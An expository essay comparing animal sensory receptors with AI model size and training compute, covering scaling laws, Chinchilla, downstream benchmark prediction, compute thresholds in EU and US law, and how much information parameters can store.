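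The swallowtail does not seem to use all six receptor classes for colour. An eye that compares its receptors has one fewer region of fine discrimination than it has colour channels, so the swallowtail's three regions suggest four channels. *Combined pigmentary and structural effects tune wing scale coloration to color vision* identifies these as ultraviolet, blue, green and red, and the receptor noise model led to the same four. Chen and colleagues think the other two classes, violet and broadband, probably serve other purposes, such as detecting particular signals or dim light. Predicting fine discrimination from the swallowtail's many receptors would have been correct, but the number of receptors does not explain the result, because humans also reach about 1 nm with three classes.

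Chen and colleagues found even more variety in the common bluebottle, another swallowtail relative. They recorded from 355 receptor cells in males and identified 15 distinct spectral sensitivities, the most anyone had reported in an insect. They grouped these into six classes because several were variants of blue, green or red. They found only five light-absorbing proteins in the receptors, and much of the additional variety comes from coloured filters in the eye and mixtures of proteins within single cells. Four of the fifteen types occur only in the upper part of the eye, eight only in the lower part, and three in both, so no part of the eye contains them all.

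No one has tested the bluebottle's colour discrimination. Chen and colleagues think the butterfly probably doesn't compare all 15 signals, since its eye resembles that of *P. xuthus* and four channels should be enough to cover the spectrum. They suggest that some of the extra receptors help males recognise the wing colours of other butterflies in fast flight. If so, those receptors are useful, but a test of colour discrimination would not reveal what they are for.

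### Smell and the number of receptor genes

Receptor counts are much larger in smell. Mice have about 1,100 working olfactory receptor genes and humans have about 350, according to Shepherd's *The Human Sense of Smell* (2004). This difference did not predict sensitivity to eight odours associated with mould. *Olfactory sensitivity for mold-associated odorants in CD-1 mice and spider monkeys* reports that mice were more sensitive than spider monkeys to all eight, but no more sensitive than humans. The relative size of the olfactory bulb, where the brain first processes smell, did not rank the species correctly either. The bulb makes up 2.0% of brain volume in mice, 0.09% in spider monkeys and 0.01% in humans.

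The ranking also varies with the odour. In *Olfactory Sensitivity for Six Predator Odorants*, mice were more sensitive to the alcohol version of one sulphur compound than to the ester version, and humans showed the opposite pattern. The paper suggests that the two species have different sets of receptors. *Breastfeeding, bonding, and olfaction* cites research in which humans outperformed dogs and mice on certain odours. That research described the idea that humans have a poor sense of smell as a nineteenth-century myth.

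An experiment with mice suggests why receptor counts predict so little. In *Single olfactory receptors set odor detection thresholds*, Dewan, Cichy and colleagues (2018) deleted receptor genes and measured how well the mice detected the odours to which those receptors respond. Removing even a single receptor type made detection worse, and the most sensitive receptor alone set the threshold. If three receptor types respond to an odour at concentrations of 1, 10 and 100 units, the animal's threshold is 1. Losing the first type raises it to 10, but losing either of the others, or adding a fourth that responds at 50, changes nothing. A larger repertoire makes it more likely that some receptor is very sensitive to a given odour, but does not guarantee it.

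Dewan and colleagues also increased the number of nerve cells carrying the most sensitive receptor, but detection did not improve. In colour vision, pooling more cells reduces noise and should lower the detection threshold. So even the rule that more cells of one type help does not automatically apply from one sense to another.

Shepherd's argument that humans have a good sense of smell relies partly on evidence that rats can lose up to 80% of the relevant layer of the olfactory bulb without a significant effect on detection or discrimination. He infers that 350 receptor types are more than enough. If that conclusion extends to the faintest detectable odours, it is hard to reconcile with the deletion experiment. The rat results are still compatible with that experiment if the rats were tested with odours strong enough for many receptors to respond.

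Some geneticists still infer how sensitive an animal's sense of smell is from its number of receptor genes. *Comparative Analysis of Olfactory Receptor Repertoires Sheds Light on the Diet Adaptation*, a study of the giant panda's genome, found 608 working receptor genes in the Asian black bear, more than in the five other species it compared. It concluded that the bear's sense of smell may be more developed. The inference may be correct, but confirming it would require testing the bears' detection thresholds.

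### Adding a pigment to monkeys and mice

Species differ in many ways besides their receptors, whereas gene transfer comes closer to changing only one part. Male squirrel monkeys are red-green colour-blind, while some females have three cone classes. In *Gene therapy for red–green colour blindness in adult primates* (2009), Mancuso, Hauswirth and colleagues injected a virus carrying the human L-pigment gene beneath the retinas of two colour-blind adult monkeys that lacked the pigment. An estimated 15 to 36% of their M cones then made L pigment as well as their own, which gave the monkeys a third kind of cone.

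The monkeys had to touch a patch of coloured dots among grey ones, in one of three positions on a screen. The dots varied in brightness, so the monkeys could not find the patch by brightness alone. For more than a year before treatment, both animals failed to find blue-green and red-violet patches. About 20 weeks after the injections, when the new gene should have been strongly active, they began to succeed, and they kept the ability for more than two years. An earlier version of the virus had produced no measurable L pigment, and the one monkey tested after receiving it was still colour-blind a year later, so the injection itself is unlikely to explain the improvement.

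Every animal with two cone classes has a hue that it cannot tell from grey, and the new pigment might only have moved that hue to another part of the spectrum. To rule this out, Mancuso and colleagues tested further hues across the range where it could have moved, and the monkeys distinguished them all from grey. The receptor count had correctly predicted a new ability, but not how fine that ability would be. The treated monkeys' thresholds for the new colours averaged 0.08 on a standard colour scale, while an untreated female with three cone classes had thresholds below 0.03.

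The ability appeared at about the same time as the pigment, so Mancuso and colleagues conclude that the monkeys used existing circuits without rewiring. *Plasticity in perception* leaves open how far the visual system recalibrated itself. *Unsupervised Learning of Cone Spectral Classes from Natural Images* adds that better discrimination need not mean the brain represents colour along a new dimension. Either way, the monkeys could tell apart colours they had previously confused.

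In mice, the same human pigment produced new colour vision in one arrangement but not in another. *Primate color vision* (Jacobs, 2008) describes a first attempt in which about 80% of the cones made the human pigment alongside the mouse's own M pigment. The mice could detect light at least 30 nm further towards the red, but they failed every test for new colour vision. Most of their cones contained both pigments, so the animals had little difference between cones to compare. The treated monkeys also had cones with mixed pigments, but most of their M cones were unchanged.

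Researchers then replaced the mouse's M gene with the human gene on one X chromosome, so that females with one copy of each made the two pigments in separate cones. UCSB's *Genetic Modification Enables Mice to See New Colors* (2007) reports that these mice picked the odd panel out of three in 80% of trials, while normal mice scored one third, the rate expected from guessing. The team had chosen mice with roughly equal numbers of the two cone types. Two other mice with the added pigment failed, and Phillips reports in *New clues to why we see red* that their cone ratios were relatively skewed. Even the successful mice needed thousands of training trials, which may mean that the new signal was faint or hard for them to notice. A count of pigments would give three for all of these engineered females, and also for the colour-blind mice from the first attempt.

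An added pigment can work immediately, probably because the retina already makes suitable comparisons. Near the centre of a primate's gaze, nerve cells called midget ganglion cells compare the signal from one or a few cones with the signals from the cones around them. This comparison picks out fine detail, and it also carries colour if some of the cones have a different pigment. Mice have no midget cells, but in the engineered females each cone type formed patches nearly as large as the areas that ganglion cells collect signals from. Jacobs thinks this match in size may have allowed the comparison.

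Women with four cone types also have midget cells, yet most of them gain little from the fourth type. A partial explanation is that their shifted pigment is so close to one they already have. It peaks within about 12 nm of their L pigment, whereas the human pigment in the mice peaks 46 nm from the mouse's M pigment. Jordan and colleagues suggest that the much stronger signal from comparing L and M cones may mask the extra signal.

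Restoring a missing part doesn't always help either. *A demonstration of cone function plasticity after gene therapy in achromatopsia* followed four children aged 10 to 15 whose cones had not worked since birth. After treatment, only two of them showed strong evidence of new cone signals in the visual cortex.

### When a missing receptor settles the matter

Cats are the best case for inferring what an animal can't do from the receptors it lacks. In most mammals, the sweet receptor consists of two proteins, T1R2 and T1R3. Li, Li and colleagues (2005), in *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar*, found that cats make T1R3 normally but have a broken gene for T1R2, with 247 DNA letters missing from one section and several premature stop signals. Six more domestic cats, a tiger and a cheetah had the same deletion. The team found no trace of the T1R2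 protein in cats' taste buds.

Cats' behaviour is consistent with their broken gene. *Cats and Carbohydrates* reports that cats offered plain water and sugar water do not distinguish between the two, and that lions, which have the same broken gene, show no preference for sugars or sweeteners. A preference test alone cannot show whether an animal is unable to taste sugar or indifferent to it. But recordings from cats' taste nerves show responses to salt, acids, bitter substances and amino acids, and none to sucrose. Together with the broken gene, these recordings make inability to taste sugar a much better explanation than indifference.

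A missing receptor is stronger evidence than an extra one because an ability can need several parts at once. If cats need T1R2 to detect sugar, losing it removes the ability, whatever else they have. A cat with T1R2 would still need T1R3, a nerve that carries the signal and a brain that uses it. Similarly, the owl monkey has only one cone pigment, and tests confirm that it has no colour vision. A field observer might easily assume otherwise, because one species forages by day on brightly coloured flowers.

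But a missing part shows that an animal lacks an ability only if no other part can do the job. Birds lack the T1R2 gene too, yet hummingbirds live on nectar. *Functional Analyses of Bitter Taste Receptors in Domestic Cats (Felis catus)* explains that hummingbirds detect sugar with a receptor that originally responded to amino acids. Humans with only two working cone classes can behave as if they had three in tests with large, dim fields, because their rods contribute a third signal.

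The octopus may be a more radical exception. It has one visual pigment, so by the principle of univariance it should be colour-blind. Stubbs and Stubbs proposed in 2016 that it might detect colour from blur. A simple lens brings short wavelengths into focus closer to the lens than long ones. An octopus could in principle shift its focus, find the setting at which an edge looks sharpest, and infer the wavelength. Univariance would still hold for each image, but the animal would be comparing images taken at different focus settings, and counting its receptors would miss that comparison.

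Other researchers have questioned the proposal. The mechanism would need edges or fine texture, because a uniform surface looks the same at every focus. The animal would also need to know how far away the object is, since distance changes the focus too. Most natural surfaces also reflect a broad range of wavelengths, which are never all sharp at once. *Comparative visual ecology of cephalopods from different habitats* describes experiments in which common octopuses recognised objects by brightness but failed every colour discrimination trial. A few older studies did report colour vision, but according to *The Eye of the Common Octopus (Octopus vulgaris)* they did not control brightness properly. The same review notes that none of these studies was designed to test for colour from blur. Until an octopus passes a test with suitable edges and proper brightness controls, colour-blindness is the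 better-supported conclusion.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

These results apply most directly to an AI system's input channels. A model that receives only text cannot report the colour of a car in a photograph unless the text or another source available to it supplies the answer. As with the hummingbird, one has to check for other sources of the information before concluding that the ability is absent. Adding an image encoder, like adding a pigment, makes new information available, but the rest of the system has to be able to use it. One cannot tell from the number of encoders how fine a difference the system can detect.

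Unlike receptors, parameters store what a model has learned and process information that has already entered, so their nearest counterparts in an animal are the connections between nerve cells. The mantis shrimp's twelve receptor classes are therefore not evidence that a larger neural network gains nothing from its size. Training also adjusts a model's parameters together, whereas the monkeys' new pigment had to work with circuits that had developed without it. Extra parameters are therefore more likely to contribute something, though this is not guaranteed.

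Species differ in the whole design of the eye as well as in the number of receptors. Comparing a small and a large version of one AI model is closer to comparing a monkey before and after gene therapy, where a count is more likely to predict what changes.

Training compute is the amount of computation used to train a model, so it has no counterpart among the parts of an eye. The closest parallel in these experiments is practice. The engineered mice needed thousands of trials before they used their new pigment, and counting their cones would not reveal that training. How much ability a given amount of training produces depends on the learner, the material and the method, so evidence about it has to come from AI models themselves.

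## The view that size and training compute predict capability

Scaling laws give people better evidence for inferring a model's ability from its size and training compute than people had for inferring a mantis shrimp's ability from its receptors. When developers train language models that differ mainly in scale, their errors fall along a smooth curve, and a curve fitted to small models predicts the errors of larger ones.

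This error is called the loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or 13.5%. Some researchers quote perplexity, which is e to the power of the loss (7.4 in this case).

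Predicting the next token well can require other abilities. For example, a model that reliably predicts the last line of a worked calculation needs some way of doing the calculation. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of OpenAI, argues that most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a huge body of data. If training builds many abilities at once in this way, a single number might track them all, whereas an extra receptor in an eye adds sensitivity to one band of light.

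### The first scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They left out the parameters that merely store a representation of each token or position, because the trend was cleaner without them. When data was plentiful, the loss followed a power law in the number of parameters N:

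L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Doubling the parameter count N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95. The corresponding exponent for training compute is 0.050, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, provided the developer allocates it well. The improvement per doubling is small but held over several orders of magnitude.

The experiments also showed that some counts, such as the number of layers, are uninformative. A model with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a model with 48 narrower ones and a similar number of parameters. Holders of this view therefore claim only that total size, data and compute predict ability, not that every count of parts does.

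Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with more compute should spend most of it on a larger model. They advised a developer with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer. Developers built models accordingly. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both learned from about 300 billion tokens.

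### Gopher and Chinchilla

Two years later, DeepMind researchers found that this advice was wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted their losses to the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N and D again stand for parameters and training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can know exactly how a sentence will continue. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

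They then trained a model called Chinchilla on roughly the same compute budget as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Putting both models into the formula gives these results:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
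| Loss from limited size (A/N^α) | 0.0521 | 0.0835 |
| Loss from limited training (B/D^β) | 0.2511 | 0.1632 |
| Predicted loss (L) | 1.993 | 1.937 |

Compared with Gopher, Chinchilla's smaller size raises its predicted loss by 0.03, but its additional training text lowers it by almost 0.09. By this estimate Chinchilla also used about 17% more compute, but that explains little of the difference, because spending 17% more compute on extra text for Gopher would lower its predicted loss by only about 0.01.

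The published constants were faulty. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a figure in the original paper and found that the constants fitted them poorly. The fitting procedure had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over data points instead of adding them up. The faulty constants implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself was trained on 20. A new fit gave E = 1.817, A = 482.0, α = 0.348, B = 2085.4 and β = 0.366, and a best ratio of about 20. With these constants, the predicted losses are 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla, so Chinchilla is still ahead, but by half as much as before.

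The original paper also gave an interval only 0.001 wide for the exponent that relates the best model size to compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) re-estimated the exponent and gave an interval more than forty times wider, centred on 0.50. That central value agrees with the main finding of 2022, that developers should increase model size and training text in equal proportion.

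The formula also shows why a best ratio exists. At fixed compute, 1% more parameters means 1% fewer tokens. The extra parameters reduce the size term A/N^α by α per cent of its value, and the missing tokens raise the training term B/D^β by β per cent of its value. The best split is the one where these effects cancel:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

With the corrected constants, the two sides are almost balanced for Chinchilla, at 0.028 and 0.027. For Gopher they are 0.017 and 0.048, so it had far too many parameters for its training data. A model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would need roughly 2 trillion parameters to match Chinchilla, which has 70 billion.

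Chinchilla also did better than Gopher on actual tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 academic subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% of questions correctly and Gopher 60.0%. On 62 tasks from another collection, BIG-bench, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. But Chinchilla did worse in four of the MMLU subjects (college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic) and on four BIG-bench tasks, including mathematical induction. The two models also differed in their optimiser, tokeniser and mixture of training text, so the split of compute may not account for the whole improvement.

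Parameter count therefore fails as a predictor by the scaling laws' own standards, since Gopher has four times as many parameters as the model that beat it. Training compute does better, but it can't separate the two models either, because their budgets were nearly equal. It predicts loss well only if you also know how the developer divided it between model size and training data. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. A developer who expects heavy use may prefer to train a smaller model for longer, because it costs less to run.

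### From loss to a named skill

The most direct evidence that training compute predicts problem-solving ability as well as loss comes from comparing models' test scores with estimates of their training compute. Denain (2025) made this comparison on two difficult benchmarks in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, written for the research institute Epoch AI. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP scored near chance on it, and some scored below chance because they mishandled the question format. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose by about 17 points per tenfold increase, though with much more scatter.

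These trends are real, but they are too coarse for comparing two similar models. At 12 points per tenfold increase, doubling the compute should add 3.6 points. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the score of a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of about 3.6 points from the choice of questions alone. Denain also notes that newer models beat older ones trained with the same compute, and that the data leave out many of the best models because no compute estimates exist for them.

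Predictions become much tighter when one team controls everything except scale. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, make the strongest recent case for the view. In 130 experiments at Apple, they trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. For models with 20 tokens per parameter, they found that accuracy Q follows a simple law in training compute C:

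−ln Q = A / C^α

A and α are constants that the researchers fit separately for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescale the score so that guessing scores zero. If α were 0.2, for example, ten times the compute would multiply −ln Q by 0.63, which would raise a score of 5% to 15%, 50% to 65%, and 90% to 94%. The law therefore produces the S-shaped curve that many benchmarks show, with slow progress at both ends.

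The team tested the law by fitting it to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicting the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more. The predictions, made before anyone tested the larger models, were off by 2 percentage points on average. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A version of the law with separate terms for parameters and tokens did about as well on models with other ratios of tokens to parameters. The law thus predicted specific skills well from compute, but the team used only one architecture and two mixtures of training data. It also excluded results less than 5 points above chance from the fit because they were too noisy, so the law cannot be used to predict when a model that scores near chance will start to succeed.

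Krajewski and colleagues were answering earlier work that had found such predictions unreliable. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the problem to how researchers score multiple-choice tests. The probability that a model gives to the correct answer rises fairly steadily with compute. But the model gets the point only if that probability is higher than the probability of each wrong option, and those change with compute too. Suppose a small model gives 2% to the correct answer and 1% to the most tempting wrong one, with the rest spread over other text. A larger model gives them 6% and 8%. The larger model gives the correct answer three times the probability, so its loss on that answer is lower, but it gets the question wrong.

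One study measured how closely performance tracks compute in five families of models. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the probability a model gave the correct answer correlated strongly with compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. Comparing that probability with those of the other options reduced the share to 40%, and scoring each answer as simply right or wrong weakened the correlation further. Averaging over many questions hides much of this irregularity, so a total score can follow a smooth curve while individual questions do not. The curve is therefore less useful for predicting whether a model can do one particular thing.

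Performance on whole tasks can also be irregular. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 (39%) on which performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, performance was noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, rose and fell, or got worse as loss fell. Small changes to an experiment could also change the pattern. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, rose and fell in one set of experiments but improved steadily in another that gave a different number of answer choices.

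The 39% figure comes from one collection of tasks, and some of the irregular results reflect the experiments more than the models. Scores on BoolQ, a reading test, seemed to show no trend in one data set because the models in it had similar losses, but a trend appeared when Lourie and colleagues looked at a wider range of losses. They also disagree with Krajewski and colleagues less than it seems. Lourie and colleagues show that developers cannot assume performance on an untested task will follow a smooth curve. The experiments by Krajewski and colleagues at Apple show that a developer who checks for a smooth curve, and then changes only scale, can often extrapolate it a moderate distance.

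A developer who knows a model's loss can use it instead of compute to predict capability. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), earlier research found that models with equal loss have similar capabilities even if they differ in size, architecture or tokeniser, as long as they were trained on the same data. The link is weaker when the data differs. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) found that openly available models with the same average loss on a task's text could perform differently on the task itself. It attributes this to the average counting every token equally, whereas a task may depend on a few of them. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) also cites models with identical pretraining loss that differ substantially in what they can do.

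Some leading developers now want to use loss to make safety decisions. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures in November 2026 and proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of its own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Their graph plots loss against release date, so it does not separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods.

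Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now chief science officer at Anthropic, replied with figures from his own company. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) still considers loss an excellent tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he cautions that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, for example, that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

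### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers instead use compute to decide which models deserve attention, preferably before release. Heim and Koessler (2024) give the fullest defence of this use in *Training Compute Thresholds*, and their argument does not depend on compute being an accurate measure of capability. They say that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Because none of these correlations is perfect, they call compute "only a crude proxy" for capability and an even cruder one for risk.

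They favour it anyway because it is practical for regulators. A developer can estimate compute from the planned model size and data before there is a model to test. Anyone who rents out computing power can check the figure without seeing the model or its data. A single Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations, so reaching 10²⁵ would take about 53,000 such chips for a week. Heim and Koessler's optimistic estimate in 2024 put the cost of renting that much computing power at about $7 million. A threshold at that level therefore does not affect most university groups and small companies.

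Training compute is also harder to manipulate than a test score. A developer could make a model do badly on one benchmark without making it much less useful, but cutting its training compute would normally make the model worse. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that this argument weakens as training methods improve.

They conclude that a threshold should act as an initial filter. A company whose model crosses it should have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results should determine which further safeguards are necessary. Regulators in other fields already use simple quantities this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, carries out a full ecological risk assessment only if the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, by Matteo Pistillo and colleagues at the Institute for Law & AI, reaches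 a similar conclusion. It treats a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and recommends a procedure for updating it. It also distinguishes loss, which falls smoothly as compute increases, from real-world capabilities, which sometimes improve suddenly. Early versions of GPT-3 could do almost no arithmetic, for example, but performance rose well above chance at about 2 × 10²² FLOP.

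The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The provider can argue that its model poses no such risk despite its compute, but the burden of proof is on the provider. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its benchmark results or its number of users. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

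In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it. Several states have since passed their own laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models above the same threshold and requires developers to report serious safety incidents. Only companies with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses the 10²⁶ threshold. Illinois also has a law on advanced models, SB 315.

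Even supporters of compute thresholds expect them to go out of date, though they disagree about whether they will need to rise or fall. More efficient training is a reason to lower a threshold, since a model can reach the same capability with less compute. But Heim and Koessler report that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold each year. At that rate it grows tenfold every 20 months, and a fixed threshold covers a growing number of ordinary models. If testing shows that those models pose little risk, a regulator has good reason to raise the threshold and concentrate on the most advanced ones. Falling chip prices are another reason to raise it, because they bring smaller companies within its scope.

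The AI Act lets the Commission amend the figure, but as of December 2026 the presumption still starts at 10²⁵ FLOP. The latest update to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) records that the EU amended the Act in 2026. The amended version will take full effect in 2028.

### What a filter needs and what a capability claim needs

A filter should miss few dangerous models, but it can tolerate many false alarms if the closer tests that follow are affordable. Suppose developers release 200 models in a year, and 10 have some dangerous ability. A compute threshold picks out 40 models, including 9 of those 10. It works fairly well as a filter, because regulators can leave the other 160 models alone and miss only one dangerous model. But 31 of the 40 models above the threshold lack the dangerous ability, so anyone who concluded that a model was dangerous because it crossed the threshold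 would be wrong more than three times out of four.

The numbers are invented, but they show why a defence of compute thresholds does not support a claim about a single model. A threshold fails when it misses a risky model, while false alarms are only a drawback. Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks. The Commission can partly address this by designating models below 10²⁵ FLOP, but only if someone has noticed what such a model can do. More efficient methods and reasoning training, a form of reinforcement learning, could make misses more common.

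Training compute lets a developer predict a particular model's capability more accurately than an outsider can. A developer who trains a larger version of its own model, with the same design and data, can often predict an average benchmark score to within a few points, as the Apple experiments show. An outsider who knows only that a rival's model took 10²⁵ FLOP can't match that accuracy without knowing how the developer divided the compute between parameters and text, what the text contained, and how much further training followed. From the compute figure alone, the outsider can reasonably expect the model to be better overall than one trained by similar methods with a hundredth of the compute, but can't tell whether it has mastered formal logic, which Chinchilla handled worse than Gopher.

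## The view that components only set limits

An outsider who can't predict from a model's size what it will do may still be able to rule some things out. Some people use component counts only for this purpose, because they think counting a system's parts can show that it lacks an ability, but rarely that it has one.

A count of components is sometimes enough to show that a system can't do a task, because it can rule out every possible arrangement of the parts. Ten on-off switches have 1,024 settings, so they cannot record a choice among 2,000 options. But showing that a system can do a task requires knowing that its actual arrangement works, and the number of switches gives no information about how they are set.

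### How much a network can store

A parameter that takes up 8 bits of memory can't hold more than 8 bits of information. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how close trained models come to this limit. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and trained language models on their biographies. Because the facts were random, a model had to store them rather than infer them. Specifying one of 67,200 possible birth dates takes about 16 bits (log₂ 67,200), and the other four facts take about 31 more.

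Once each fact had appeared about 1,000 times in training, models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter, or the facts about roughly one person for every 25 parameters. With only 100 appearances, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. Junk text had an even larger effect. When the training text contained seven times as much junk as useful text, models stored one-twentieth as much of the useful knowledge at 100 appearances. Models with the same number of parameters can therefore differ greatly in how many facts they hold.

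In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used random strings of tokens instead of facts. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As the researchers added strings, the amount a model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the memory for each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. A different set-up in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave 0.78 bits per parameter.

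For a model with 7 billion parameters, these figures imply the following amounts of stored information:

| Basis | Bits per parameter | Total for 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.78 | 0.7 gigabytes |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | 2 | 1.8 gigabytes |
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 3.2 gigabytes |
| Absolute limit with 16-bit parameters | 16 | 14 gigabytes |

Only the last row is strictly a limit. The others are amounts that training achieved, and Morris and colleagues point out that a better training method might achieve more. Allen-Zhu and Li wrote that models "can and only can" store 2 bits per parameter. Treating that figure as a ceiling would have ruled out the 3.6 bits that Morris and colleagues measured a year later, although the two experiments used different kinds of data.

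Even the absolute limit rules out some claims. Morris and colleagues mention a model whose 8 billion parameters take up about 32 gigabytes and whose training text took up about 7 terabytes. Storing all of that text word for word would require compressing it more than 200-fold, far beyond what text compression achieves, though the model could still have memorised any particular passage.

### Estimating a model's size from obscure facts

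The storage limit also works in reverse, because a model that stores a given number of facts must have enough parameters to hold them. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) uses this idea to estimate the size of models whose developers do not disclose it.

Li assembled 1,400 questions about facts that a model cannot work out, such as the founding year of a little-known museum or the research field of a rarely cited computer scientist. Li used six reference models of increasing size to sort the questions into seven levels of 200. Each question's level is that of the smallest model to answer it correctly, and the hardest level contains questions that all six got wrong. In the revised paper, Li drops 89 ambiguous questions and scores each model by its average share of correct answers across the levels.

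Li then compared the scores of 93 open models with their known sizes, which range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose by 15.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters, and this straight-line relationship accounted for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910). Using the line to estimate a model's size from its score gives an error band of about 3.2-fold in either direction. The band is wide because a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in size. If a model scores 8 points above the typical score for its size, the estimate is too large by a factor of 10^(8/15.9), or about 3.2.

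Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted the scores better (R² = 0.67) than active parameters (R² = 0.41). Similarly, Allen-Zhu and Li tested mixture-of-experts models that used only 8.8% of their parameters at a time, and found that ordinary models of the same total size stored only 1.3 times as much. Total parameters are therefore better for estimating how many facts a model stores, even though the usual formula for training compute uses active parameters.

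Newer models did not store more facts for their size. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, factual scores at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The Densing Law, a proposed rule that capability per parameter doubles every few months, predicts a rise of about 1.3 points a month. Scores on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, however, rose by about 2 points a month at a given size.

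These results support claims about rare facts. Even a recent model will probably fail most questions about obscure museums if it has a billion parameters and no search tool. Letting models reason in writing before they answered raised their scores by only 2.3 points on average, and not at all at the hardest level. But the results don't show how well a model reasons, because better training can make reasoning more compact, whereas an arbitrary founding year still takes about 9 bits to store.

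The strict storage limit contributes little to Li's size estimates. At 10 bits per fact, the answers to all 1,400 questions take up 14,000 bits, which would fit into 7,000 parameters at 2 bits each. The estimates of billions or trillions of parameters come from the fitted line, so they depend on closed models being trained similarly to open ones.

In *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Sturgeon and Chan tested the first version of the paper, which estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. That version deducted points for wrong answers, but its code raised any negative score for a level to zero, contrary to the paper's description. Small models gave more wrong answers, so this mostly raised their scores and narrowed the gap with large models. A given lead in score therefore implied a much larger difference in size. Sturgeon and Chan also flagged 131 questions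 as ambiguous or wrong. After they corrected both problems, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion, with a range from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion.

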